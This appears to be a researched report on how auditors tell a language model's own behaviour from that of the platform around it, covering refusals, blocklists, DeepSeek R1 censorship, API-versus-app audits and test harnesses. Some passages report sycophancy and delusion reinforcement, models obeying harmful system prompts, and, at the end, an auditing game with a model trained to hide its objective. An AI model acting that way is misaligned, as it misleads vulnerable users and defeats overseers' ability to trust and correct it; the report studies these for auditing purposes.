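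Ablove and colleagues found word-for-word identical refusals that seemed to come from the models themselves, with no sign of a block in the data. Identical wording may therefore not indicate a canned message, although people often assume it does. These refusals appeared less regularly than blocks at the input stage. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in about three of five runs, while four of the services blocked the same questions at the input stage every time.

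Consistency across runs does not distinguish a learned refusal from an output filter. An output filter blocked answers to 349 questions in at least one of five runs, but only 29 of those questions were blocked in all five, presumably because the filter reacts to the model's wording, which varies between runs. At temperature 0, a learned refusal could also be as consistent as an input block.

A fast refusal is also weak evidence. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected over 700,000 answers to sensitive prompts from 15 models. Among the models they reached online, moderated answers (refused, evasive or hedged) took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0 seconds for other answers. They suggest that early filtering may explain the difference. But the moderated answers were also shorter, with a median of 398 characters against 906, and a model needs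 less time to write a shorter answer.

A fixed list is easier to recognise, because it blocks a name in any context. A model might decline to speculate about a person's crimes but still write a birthday poem for them, while a list that contains the name would block both. Training could also produce this pattern, since it can attach odd habits to particular words, as it did with OpenAI's goblins.

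### The names ChatGPT would not print

Around the start of December 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) reports that the chatbot displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer ChatGPT breaks when asked about two law professors* reports the same effect for the names Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Willison's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more names and adds that the OpenAI API was unaffected.

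The API comparison suggested that the cause was in the consumer app, but it did not rule out the model, since the app might have used a different checkpoint. The error message is further evidence for the app, because a model that has learned to avoid a name would normally write a refusal and let the conversation continue, and it is the app that closes a chat.

The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI later fixed the problem for "David Mayer" while several other names still triggered the error. OpenAI could do this easily by deleting one name from a list. Retraining the model to accept that name but not the others would be a strange and laborious way to get the same result. The evidence therefore fits an app that checked the model's answers against a list of names.

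Willison notes that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them, which suggested a reason for the list. Turley, for example, had written that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him. OpenAI then confirmed that its internal privacy tools had flagged "David Mayer", according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters. OpenAI's statement agrees with what outsiders had worked out, but they could not check it, and it does not establish how the tools matched names.

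### DeepSeek R1 in the app and in the weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It offered R1 in its own app and published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power could run the model without DeepSeek's platform.

Users soon noticed that DeepSeek's app avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes the app deleting its own answers, which suggests an output filter. Some people concluded that all the restrictions were in the app and that a downloaded copy of the model would be free of them.

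Kowatek's *No, DeepSeek isn’t uncensored if you run it locally*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, reports that *Wired* found restrictions in both DeepSeek's app and the trained model. A version running locally wrote in its visible reasoning that it should "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution. TechCrunch also found restrictions in a version hosted by another company, Groq. Neither version ran on DeepSeek's servers, so filters there could not have caused these restrictions.

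In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied the learned restrictions on a larger scale. They gathered questions about topics censored in China, some written by GPT-4o and the rest taken from Twitter and Reddit. They discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, because many models refuse such questions. Of the remainder, they kept the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030.

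R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for these questions it wrote none. It gave a standard statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused to answer in the other 2.7%. The model must have learned to skip its reasoning, because Naseh and colleagues report that the restrictions persist when people run the released model privately. Someone who saw only the app would have had good reason to suspect an input filter, since it looks as if something intervened before the model could start reasoning.

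The researchers kept only the questions that R1 censored, so the collection cannot show how often it censors sensitive questions in general. But R1 must have censored nearly nine in ten of the questions that GPT-4o wrote, because about 1,030 of those 1,164 ended up in the collection. The researchers' definition of censorship also excludes cases like the one *Wired* found, in which the model reasons first and then avoids the subject.

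The wording of a refusal can also suggest whether the model or the platform wrote it. One refusal in *R1dacted* begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and continues with a sentence about being a helpful and harmless assistant. Ablove and colleagues recorded exactly the same text 36 times from DeepSeek's chat service, which was then running a different DeepSeek model, V3. This supports their view that the model wrote it. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) quotes a different reply that early users received about Tiananmen: "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet." This may have been the platform's canned message, but a model can also learn more than one way to refuse.

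DeepSeek's service also imposed 230 blocks in the 1,200 runs, 143 of them after the answer had begun to arrive. An investigator who found either the learned refusals or the blocks could easily have stopped there and missed the other.

### Open weights as a control

Someone who runs published weights on their own computer chooses the complete input and the sampling settings, and there is no output filter unless they add one. If the model still refuses, the cause is in the weights or in the text that the chat template adds. This test gives much firmer evidence about the cause than an API can.

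The opposite result is harder to interpret. If the app refuses a question and the local copy answers it, the app might have a filter or a hidden instruction, but it might also run a different checkpoint. A company can update its hosted model without publishing the new weights.

The local copy also has to be of R1 itself. The full R1 is too large for ordinary computers, so many people ran smaller "distilled" models, which had been trained on R1's outputs. Some found no restrictions in these models and assumed that R1 had none either. Testing the full model through a third-party host is cheaper than running it locally, but it replaces DeepSeek's platform with the host's, and the host may also alter the model. It is best to test several hosts and a local copy and compare the results.

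Even if the local model and the app use the same checkpoint, the difference between their refusal rates gives only the minimum share of questions that the filter blocks. Suppose the local model refuses 30 of 100 questions and the app refuses 50, including the same 30. The filter must account for the additional 20, but it might also block some or all of the 30 that the model would have refused anyway, so it could be blocking anywhere from 20 to 50 questions. Stop reasons could narrow that range, if the provider supplies them.

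In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt and colleagues compared the published weights of the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, run on their own server, with DeepSeek's official API. They sent the same kinds of sensitive prompts to both. They counted outright refusals as hard moderation, and evasions, heavy disclaimers and false information as soft moderation.

| | Published weights | Official API |
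|---|---|---|
| Hard moderation | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Soft moderation | 23.2% | 26.8% |

Run locally, the published weights alone came close to the API's overall moderation rates, and the API did not refuse more often. These results don't suggest a filter that blocks many questions. The gap was larger on some subjects. For prompts about religion in China, the API moderated about 41% of answers and the local copy about 24%. The paper's abstract and conclusion reverse the direction of the soft moderation gap.

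A hidden instruction, different default settings or a newer checkpoint could each account for these gaps. The researchers also reached the API from 12 countries, while the local copy ran in one place. The scoring of soft moderation is another weak point. Across all the models, the team's own classifier flagged 54% of answers, while two language models used as judges flagged about 16% and 17%. The classifier counted disagreement with a hateful statement as moderation, though many readers would consider that an ordinary answer. The study tested only the API, so its results don't cover the filter that deleted answers in DeepSeek's app.

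### Moderation in the API and on the web

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek to illustrate how trained behaviour and external filters can combine, and calls the boundary between them "empirically opaque" when the weights are closed. Outsiders can sometimes locate a restriction anyway, as they did with the blocked names, but those were easy to locate because the app produced an error message, and most differences in moderation are less obvious.

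In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT (running GPT-5) answered through their APIs and their websites. They wrote 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other offensive subjects. During one week in October 2025, one person in California sent each prompt once to both products through both channels, producing 400 answers. The website prompts were typed by hand in new conversations.

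Judges then compared the two answers to each prompt and decided whether one was more moderated. The table gives the number of pairs out of 100 in which they chose each side. In most of the remaining pairs, they judged the two answers equally moderated or saw no moderation in either.

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
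| Two of the researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Every judge rated the web stricter more often than the API, and the researchers conclude that the companies apply different content policies to the two channels. The counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. If each channel were equally likely to be stricter, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to 9 would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. The researchers' own counts are too small to show a difference. Only Claude Haiku's ratings showed a clear gap, and they agreed poorly with those of the other judges. Its Cohen's kappa with GPT-4o, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.17 for ChatGPT.

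The team also ran its classifier on each answer separately. Overall, it labelled 82% of the web answers and 58% of the API answers as moderated. It labelled ChatGPT's answers as moderated more often on the web (86%) than through the API (26%), but Gemini's more often through the API (89%) than on the web (78%).

Several differences other than filtering could have affected the answers. The researchers put the same short instruction before every prompt, but it was a system prompt in the API and part of the user's message on the web. Neumann and colleagues found that moving information between these positions can change the answer. ChatGPT's GPT-5 also had a router, so some web answers may have come from a different model.

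The answers also differed in length. ChatGPT's averaged 2,752 characters on the web and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. A filter that blocks or cuts answers would not double their length, so something else must have differed, perhaps the system prompt. Longer answers also have more room for the warnings that judges count as moderation. A control set of harmless prompts could have shown whether the websites' answers were more cautious on sensitive subjects or just written differently on every subject. Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not include one and could not determine what caused the differences.

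The API was filtered too. The team wanted to use Gemini as another judge, but its API blocked every attempt to have it assess moderation, on stated safety grounds. The study therefore compares two filtered products. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found excessive agreeableness more common on the web for three of four models, and cites the moderation result as consistent with its own. Neither study could trace the differences it found to a particular feature.

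### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Their safeguards differ by design. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards for approved work in these fields and is available only to certain American organisations.

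The safeguards for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were separate from the weights and included the fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic described these safeguards as a configuration applied when the model runs.

Suppose an auditor asks both products 100 questions about virology, and Mythos 5.1 answers 90 while Fable 5.1 answers 40. If Anthropic's account is right, the difference comes entirely from the platform. An auditor who didn't know this might well conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had trained one model to be much more cautious than the other, or that one knew less biology.

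If the two products share the same model, instructions and settings, their answers to questions on ordinary subjects, such as cooking or French grammar, should have the same distribution. If the answers differed only in the fields that the safeguards cover, that would support Anthropic's account but not prove it, because a company could also train two versions of a model to differ only in those fields.

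Comparing two products built on the same model also can't show what the model would do without any safeguards. If both products refuse the same 10 virology questions, the model may have learned to refuse them, or both products may have a filter that blocks them. Outsiders can't tell which from the answers, and finding out would take something like an official test with the safeguards switched off.

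## The same questions put to the API and to the consumer product

A simple way to look for the platform's influence is to send the same question to a chat app and to its API. If the answers consistently differ, some stage between the prompt and the answer must differ too, but it could be almost any of them. A *matched comparison* keeps as many stages as possible the same in both channels, which leaves fewer explanations for any remaining difference.

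In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires to 22 language models through APIs. To find out whether chatbots adapt to their users, they also asked 15 volunteers to fill in the questionnaires themselves and then put them to the chatbots they normally used, in apps with memory functions. The comparison between API and app is unmatched, so if a volunteer's chatbot gave more anxious answers than the API did, the reason could be its stored memories, its system prompt, a different checkpoint or chance. To isolate the effect of memory, each volunteer would have to put the questionnaires to the chatbot again with memory switched off.

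### Seven chatbots and nine benchmarks

The Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues, from September 2026, is much stricter. It tested GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, three versions of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and Gemini 3 Flash in its "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The researchers collected the answers between March and May 2026.

Six of the nine benchmarks test general abilities such as arithmetic, science and common sense. The researchers used a published selection of 858 questions from these six, because the full set has 28,659 and testing through a chat website is slow. The other three are BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes; AA-Omniscience, which tests specialist knowledge; and AITA, which tests for sycophancy.

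Each system answered every question five times through each channel. The researchers submitted the questions to both channels within seconds of each other, sent everything from one network, and turned off memory and chat history. They used accounts on the same subscription tier for each provider and began each trial with a new browser profile. Their software typed the prompts instead of pasting them, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. It then reduced the websites' formatted answers to plain text, and the same program scored the answers from both channels. A researcher checked 1,280 scored answers by hand and found that the program had misread 17.

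### Where the two channels differed

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The API was also more consistent. If a system answered the same question twice, both answers were right or both were wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the interface. All seven systems did better through the API on both measures:

| System | API's lead in accuracy (points) | API's lead in repeat agreement (points) |
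|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API scored higher than the interface by a statistically significant margin in 40 of 63 comparisons. The interface scored higher in seven, but only two of those leads were statistically significant, both for GPT 5.3 Instant. It scored 3 points higher through the interface on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and 2.5 points higher on BBQ.

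The largest gap was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the sycophancy test. This test pairs a post by someone who asks whether they behaved badly, but didn't, with a rewritten version in which they did. A model fails the pair if it sides with both posters. Haiku failed about 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% through the interface. A model that condemned every poster would pass every pair, so the gap could come from a generally gentler tone in the interface, which a single sentence in a system prompt could produce.

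The sycophancy test accounts for nearly two fifths of the average accuracy gap. On the other eight benchmarks, the API leads the consumer product by an average of about 2.3 points.

GPT 5.4 Thinking had the next largest gap, 19 points on WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words or names fits a blank in a sentence. It scored 94% through the API and 75% through the interface. The gap's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across the five runs, while chance alone would give roughly 4. A fixed system prompt would affect every run about equally, so a cause that affected only some runs seems more likely, such as a temporary fault or a different checkpoint on some accounts. All the WinoGrande tests of GPT 5.4 took place on 8 March, three days after the date in the model's API name.

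Wang and colleagues compare the gaps between the API and the consumer product with the difference between two generations of a model. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points, regardless of which scored higher. GPT 5.4 Thinking differed by about as much between the two channels. The paper's abstract likens the effect of changing channels to downgrading a full model version, which is misleading because the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks.

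The systems' rankings also differed between channels. The rank correlation between the two channels averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order in both and 0 would mean no relation. It was 0.96 for AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which all seven systems scored within a few points of each other. With scores so close, repeating the API test would probably change the order too. The researchers do not report a rank correlation between two sets of API runs, so it is unclear how much of the difference in rankings came from the change of channel.

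Some reversals were larger than that. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 1.3 points higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but 3.1 points lower through the interface. The API scores would have misled someone choosing between the two for use in ChatGPT.

### Trying to reproduce the interface

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. If adding one component of the app had removed the difference, that component would have been a good candidate for the cause.

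Wang and colleagues began with system prompts that other people had circulated online. These were available for five of the seven systems, but not for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap. With the prompts, the API's repeat agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%. The accuracy gap barely changed. Wang and colleagues report that its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 gaps in their results table average only about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so they presumably calculated their figures differently, but the prompts did not close the gap by either calculation.

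The picture changes if the direction of the gaps counts, as it does in the headline figure of 3.4 points. In the same 45 comparisons, the API's average lead shrank from about 3.4 points to about 0.5. The prompts therefore lowered the API's scores by roughly the right amount overall, but often on the wrong tests:

| System and benchmark | API | API with circulated prompt | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
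| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, sycophancy | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande | 94.0% | 92.6% | 75.0% |

In the first row, the prompt reproduced the interface's score almost exactly. In the fifth, it lowered GPT 5.3 Instant's score by 25 points, a drop that did not appear in the interface, which suggests that the circulated text was wrong, incomplete or out of date. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and treat the test as only a rough check. The results are evidence against these particular texts being a full explanation, but hidden instructions in general remain a strong candidate.

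The closer match in repeat agreement is not strong evidence for the prompts either, because anything that makes a model less certain of its answers tends to lower its repeat agreement, whether or not the app does the same.

Next, the researchers varied the sampling settings for four models on two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag. They tried temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy did not change significantly for any model on either benchmark, and the largest difference between settings was 1.6 points. Sampling settings are therefore unlikely to have caused the gaps on those two benchmarks, but the largest gaps were on benchmarks the researchers did not test this way. Multiple-choice questions are also insensitive to sampling, because a model that is nearly sure of its answer will give it at any of these temperatures.

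Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases. GPT 5.4's score on HellaSwag rose from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high effort. Switching reasoning on made a bigger difference, since GPT 5.4 scored about 86% on the same test without it.

That might mean ChatGPT sometimes skipped the reasoning on WinoGrande, which could explain part of the 19-point gap but not all of it. Without reasoning, GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% on that test through the API, well above the interface's 75%.

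### Which causes are left

The audit makes some causes unlikely. The researchers sent the same text to both channels, turned off memory, and disabled tools where they could, though Gemini may sometimes have searched the web despite the instruction not to.

The choice of account does not seem to have mattered much either. The researchers repeated BBQ on four of the systems, using three accounts per provider, and found no significant difference between accounts, although one ChatGPT account scored about 3 points below the other two. The time of day explained almost none of the variation in the answers.

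The paper's main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes all 200 BBQ questions being asked in a single session. The discrepancy probably did not affect the BBQ results. When the researchers sent each question separately to Claude Haiku and GPT 5.3 Instant, the accuracy of both changed by less than one point.

Several possible causes remain untested. The app's servers may batch requests differently or calculate with less precision, a filter may alter the answer before the website displays it, and a hidden experiment may assign some requests to a different configuration.

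The most important unknown is the checkpoint, because the app and the API may run different weights under the same name. If the app ran a cheaper, quantised version of the model, it would probably make more mistakes and give less consistent answers, more so on some tests than on others. No change to the API's system prompt or temperature would reliably reproduce the app's scores. The audit found roughly this pattern, but a combination of hidden instructions and server differences would also explain it.

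If the researchers knew that the two checkpoints were the same, they could attribute the whole gap to the platform, though not to any one part of it. Otherwise, the gap could come from the platform, the model or both. Tests that detect changes in an API would not help, because they would only confirm that the two channels give different answers.

The audit does show that these products behaved differently from the APIs that researchers usually test in their place. Whatever the cause, an API score is therefore a poor substitute for a test of the product. The automatically detected differences in moderation between the two channels, described earlier, also support this conclusion, but the evidence for them is weaker.

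### Long conversations with a suggestible user

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and the consumer product using conversations instead of single questions. The Princeton-led study looked at how ChatGPT responds to a user who is drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user and opened with one of 14 messages, such as a claim that elevators were stopping on whichever floor the user had thought of.

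The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the API and ChatGPT's interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the interface, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four positive ones, such as disagreeing with the user or recommending professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. The table gives the average total per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

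| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, interface | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, interface | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much negative behaviour through the API as in the interface. The difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 14 conversations per condition. GPT-5 showed slightly less negative behaviour through the API, but that difference is less than half its standard error, too small to establish that GPT-5 behaves worse in the interface.

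Some of the striking ratios in the study depend on very few cases. Kirgis and colleagues report that GPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times more often in the interface than through the API. But the API's average of 0.02 per turn over 280 turns amounts to at most about six mild recommendations, so a few more would have changed the ratio considerably.

The graders often disagreed. On single turns, their overall scores for positive and negative behaviour correlated at 0.52, and their scores for harmful advice at only 0.09. The assistants also knew which model they were grading, at least in the interface, which could have influenced their scores. Some wrote notes about how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o. Disagreement between graders makes small differences hard to interpret, but it is unlikely to produce one as large as GPT-4o's. GPT-5 also graded all the conversations, and its scores matched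 the assistants' on whether positive or negative behaviour predominated in each condition.

Conversations are also harder to match than single questions. Only the opening message was the same in both channels, because Kimi K2 wrote every later message in response to ChatGPT's previous reply. A small difference in the first reply could therefore lead to a very different conversation.

With GPT-4o, however, the gap shrank. The API was more likely to reinforce delusions and escalate from the start, but after about 15 turns the interface had reached similar levels. A hidden instruction that lost its influence as the conversation grew longer would fit this pattern. Routing could also explain it, because OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. After one conversation about mania with GPT-4o in the interface, a research assistant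 noted that it "seemed more like the behavior of gpt 5 than 4o". GPT-4o in the interface showed more positive than negative behaviour in three of the five conversations that opened with signs of mania or psychosis, but in none of the five about conspiracy theories. A router that looked for signs of a mental health crisis could have caused that difference. The timing fits this explanation less well, since GPT-4o's recommendations of outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, whereas one would expect a router to switch models more often as the conversation got worse.

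Kirgis and colleagues had some reason to think the models were the same in both channels. OpenAI offered the two API models for testing ChatGPT's behaviour, and stated in its documentation that the GPT-5 one pointed to the version currently used in ChatGPT. The researchers could not verify this. They also reached the API through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to model providers, which added another platform to the API side of the comparison.

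Even if OpenAI's description was accurate, an API name that always points to the current version can refer to different systems in different months. The study used material from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark that had tested the same endpoints in August 2025. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive on the same 14 openings. By early October, that ratio had roughly reversed. Both ratios come from GPT-5's own grading, and human graders found only about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative in October. GPT-4o's API scores stayed roughly the same over the two months, which makes it less likely that a change in the test caused the reversal. An unannounced update to the GPT-5 endpoint is the most plausible explanation, but the scores cannot show whether OpenAI changed the weights or something around them.

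The results of the two audits also differ on which channel behaves better. In the Stanford sycophancy test, six of the seven systems did better through the API, but in the Princeton study GPT-4o did much worse through the API. The audits tested different models with different kinds of prompts, so both results may be right. A researcher who finds a problem through the API therefore cannot assume that it is milder or more serious in the app.

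### One model in two harnesses

The cause of a behaviour is much easier to identify if the tester controls the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. To play, a language model needs a *harness*, a program that sends it each state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines how much it can remember of earlier turns.

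In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two harnesses, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue from it. The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

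Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, "max" and "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is at least 36 points at every level. ARC Prize used the same model, games and effort settings for both columns, so we can attribute the difference to the harness. ARC Prize has no access to the weights, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have secretly supplied a better model to one harness, especially as there is a good explanation for the gap.

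OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gave that explanation two months earlier for a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the paper's main point.

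Neither organisation gives separate scores for the two features, so the gain can only be attributed to both together. In the bottom row of the table, where effort was set to "none", the score rose by 61.5 points. If that setting means that Astra wrote no hidden reasoning, there was little or nothing to preserve between requests, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must have produced most of that gain.

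The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. Astra's score varied by 45 points across effort levels with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, partly because there was hardly any room left for improvement. This is another interaction, so the size of the gain from the harness depends on the effort level.

Press coverage soon mixed up the two conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the apparent 92-point improvement reflected both a better model and a better harness. With the same harness, the improvement was 55 points. A different harness can help other models too; according to TNW, one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level.

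Both of Astra's scores measure the model together with surrounding software, because a model cannot play the games without a harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines both conditions.

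The Provider Adapter is probably closer to how people use the model. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both retain reasoning and use compaction. A researcher who called the API without these settings would probably underestimate how well the products handle long tasks. For short questions, by contrast, the Stanford audit found that API scores usually overestimated the products' performance.

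## What further access lets an investigator establish

ARC Prize could attribute GPT-6 Astra's higher score to the harness because it ran both harnesses itself. Outsiders rarely have that much control over a closed product, but providers can grant some of it. Each kind of access rules out some explanations for a behaviour.

### Three products and one prompt

Products A and B, described earlier, and a new example, Product C, each draw women in half of their pictures for "a portrait of a doctor". Product A has a balanced model. Product B has a model that draws women 10% of the time and a rewriter that adds "female" to four in nine prompts. Product C uses the same model as Product B and has no rewriter, but its router sends four in nine requests to a second checkpoint that draws only women. Someone who sees only the pictures can't distinguish B from C, however many they collect.

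The smallest improvement on this is access to the rewritten prompt, which some image APIs return. If four in nine rewritten prompts contain the word "female", the researcher has identified Product B. If none of them mentions gender, the rewriter did not directly specify women, but the researcher still cannot distinguish Product A from Product C.

Published system prompts with dated changes help mainly when a behaviour changes. Suppose Product B's share of women rose from 10% to 50% during one week in June. If the public file shows that the provider added an instruction that week telling the rewriter to specify gender, that edit becomes the leading explanation, though the provider could also have replaced the model in the same release.

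Fixed checkpoints can rule that out. If developers can still call the May version after the June version appears, a researcher can send the same prompt to both. If the two versions draw women equally often, new weights did not cause the rise. This test works only if each model name always refers to the same weights. Wang and colleagues reached one OpenAI model as "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" and another as "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", which presumably refers to whichever version is current. Even with a dated name, researchers have to trust the provider not to change the weights behind it.

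A request log could record which checkpoint handled each request, which experimental group the account was in, what text reached the model, and whether a filter acted. It would identify Product C, because all the excess women would come from the second checkpoint. It would also reveal a stored memory in the text that reached the model. Logs can still mislead if the router chooses checkpoints by something that itself affects the picture, such as the user's language. This problem disappears if the platform assigned accounts to checkpoints at random, as in many A/B tests, because the log then contains a proper experiment.

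An endpoint on which the researcher can switch off one stage separates all three products directly:

| | Everything on | Rewriter off | Main checkpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Product B | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Product C | 50% | 50% | 10% |

By the formula used earlier to compare endpoints, about 17 portraits per setting would usually be enough to distinguish 50% from 10%.

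Switching off one stage can affect another. For example, a rewriter that removes public figures' names keeps some requests from being blocked, so the filter may remove more pictures once the rewriter is off. If two causes have an effect only when combined, as in the example of the flattering chatbot, the researcher also has to test them together.

Providers have granted this kind of access to each other and to governments. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their APIs, and each relaxed some of the filters outside its own models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests when the system prompt encouraged it. They attribute this cooperation to the models and warn that safeguards they did not test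 might prevent it in practice. The exercise did not repeat the tests with the filters fully on, so it can't show how much the filters block. TNW reported that the UK AI Security Institute had similar access in 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

An investigator with the weights can run the model without the provider's platform, as people did with DeepSeek R1. Access to the training data can help them trace where a tendency came from. If women appear in 10% of the training pictures captioned "doctor", the data are a plausible source of Model B's habit, but if they appear in half, something else in the training probably produced it. To confirm either explanation, the investigator would have to retrain the model on different data, which few outsiders could afford.

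But weights contain no information about a router. An auditor who received only Product C's main checkpoint would measure 10% and know that something else was adding women, but not what. Wang and colleagues, citing Neumann and Singh's 2025 position paper *Caught in the Cascade*, call layers like the router the "missing middle" of audits. In one of Neumann and Singh's examples, a physician's question to a diagnostic tool passes through privacy filters, software that standardises medical terms, and a knowledge base before it reaches the model, and the physician may not know about any of these layers.

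### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can measure how much each kind of access helps.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it when questioned. Three teams given the weights and a sample of the training data all found the objective. A fourth team had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts.

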